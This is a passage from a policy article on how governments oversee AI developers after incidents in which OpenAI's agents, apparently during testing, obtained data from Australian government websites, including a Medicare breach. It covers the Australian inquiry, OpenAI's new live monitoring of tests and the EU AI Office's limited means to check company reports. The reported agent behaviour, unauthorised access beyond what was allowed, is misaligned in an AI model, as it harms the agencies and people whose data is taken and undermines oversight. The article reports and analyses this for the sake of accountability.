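Kwon apologised and answered questions. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has confirmed its agents obtained data from at least five federal and state government websites, and has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the company's email. Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian case.

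The committee had to take most of this on trust. The internal documents parliament obtained were almost 100 pages of emails and text messages from the Australian government's files, provided after a senator asked for them. They establish when OpenAI contacted officials, but they can't show what OpenAI's staff discussed between August and September.

At the hearing, Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in training as tests run, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he said this had enabled the company to tell New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI's review of past tests goes back to November 2025.

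Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans an AI safety law for 2027. A duty that begins when a model causes harm in Australia, even if no one sells the model, would avoid the EU's difficulty with the date of release. The government is also examining whether the Medicare breach was illegal. Laws against computer intrusion apply whether or not a product is on the market, but they generally require that someone intended the unauthorised access, and OpenAI says the breaches were accidental.

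### Checking what a company says

The AI Office would need enough specialists to check what the companies tell it. Stan reported in July that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Earlier in 2026, about 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

OpenAI's own investigation shows how large the task is. In the week before the Sydney hearing, the company said it was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, using about 7,000 specialised chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, two months would cost about $30 million. The AI Office could not repeat such a search even if OpenAI handed over all the data, and Virkkunen's remark about companies not knowing what their agents do suggests that OpenAI's search may miss incidents.

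Rather than read everything, a regulator could choose a few weeks of testing at random, ask for the complete logs, and have outside experts compare them with the developer's report. One serious omission would be a reason to look further. Employees and business customers can also supply evidence the developer leaves out. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened reporting channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models.

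For now, the office relies heavily on the developers' own accounts. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell make the same complaint in an open letter to EU leaders, according to Uuk. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

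Companies have a financial reason not to lie, because the Commission can fine them as much for a false or misleading answer as for breaking the safety duties. It can have its fines enforced through the courts of any EU country, but probably not in the United States. That limit matters most for developers with no business in Europe. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office or customers in the EU, has refused to accept several fines of €20 million or more from European privacy regulators, who have struggled to collect them. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have European customers and income they could lose.

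Political pressure may be a greater obstacle than collection. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. An EU official admitted to AFP that Europe's dependence on American technology makes it harder to confront the companies. The United States has already retaliated over another EU digital law. In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under that law, and later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed it, from entering the country.

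The US government may find it harder to object to questions that American officials are also asking. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny, and Virkkunen told ECO that several US states were investigating. But these inquiries would not make the US government accept a European fine.

### Why developers answer anyway

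The companies have already given foreign governments much information that those governments had little power to demand. Both briefed the Commission before announcing the July incidents, when its enforcement powers had not yet begun, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Kwon flew to Sydney, though Australian officials had no power to make him. A developer that wants governments and large companies as customers has strong reason to avoid appearing to hide a break-in from one of them.

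The Act also lets the Commission avoid much of the dispute over testing by waiting until a developer sells a model in the EU. The Commission can then demand the model's technical documents, which cover how the company trained and tested it. It can also ask how the company protects the models it already sells, and the answers will cover unreleased models too if the company uses the same security systems for them. For any model that eventually reaches Europe, the exemption may therefore mostly delay the Commission's questions rather than prevent them.

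Changes made for one government can also help others. OpenAI's live monitoring of tests protects American hospitals as much as Australian ministries. The company acted partly because of the Hugging Face attack and pressure at home, but questions from Australia gave it another reason to act and put its promises on the public record, where later regulators can check them.

This route fails for a model that a developer never offers in Europe. If a company uses its best model only in-house, or shares it only with selected American partners, the Commission has no sale to block and, on the narrow interpretation, no right to the model's test records. Voluntary access can be slow. ENISA waited months to test Mythos, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again.
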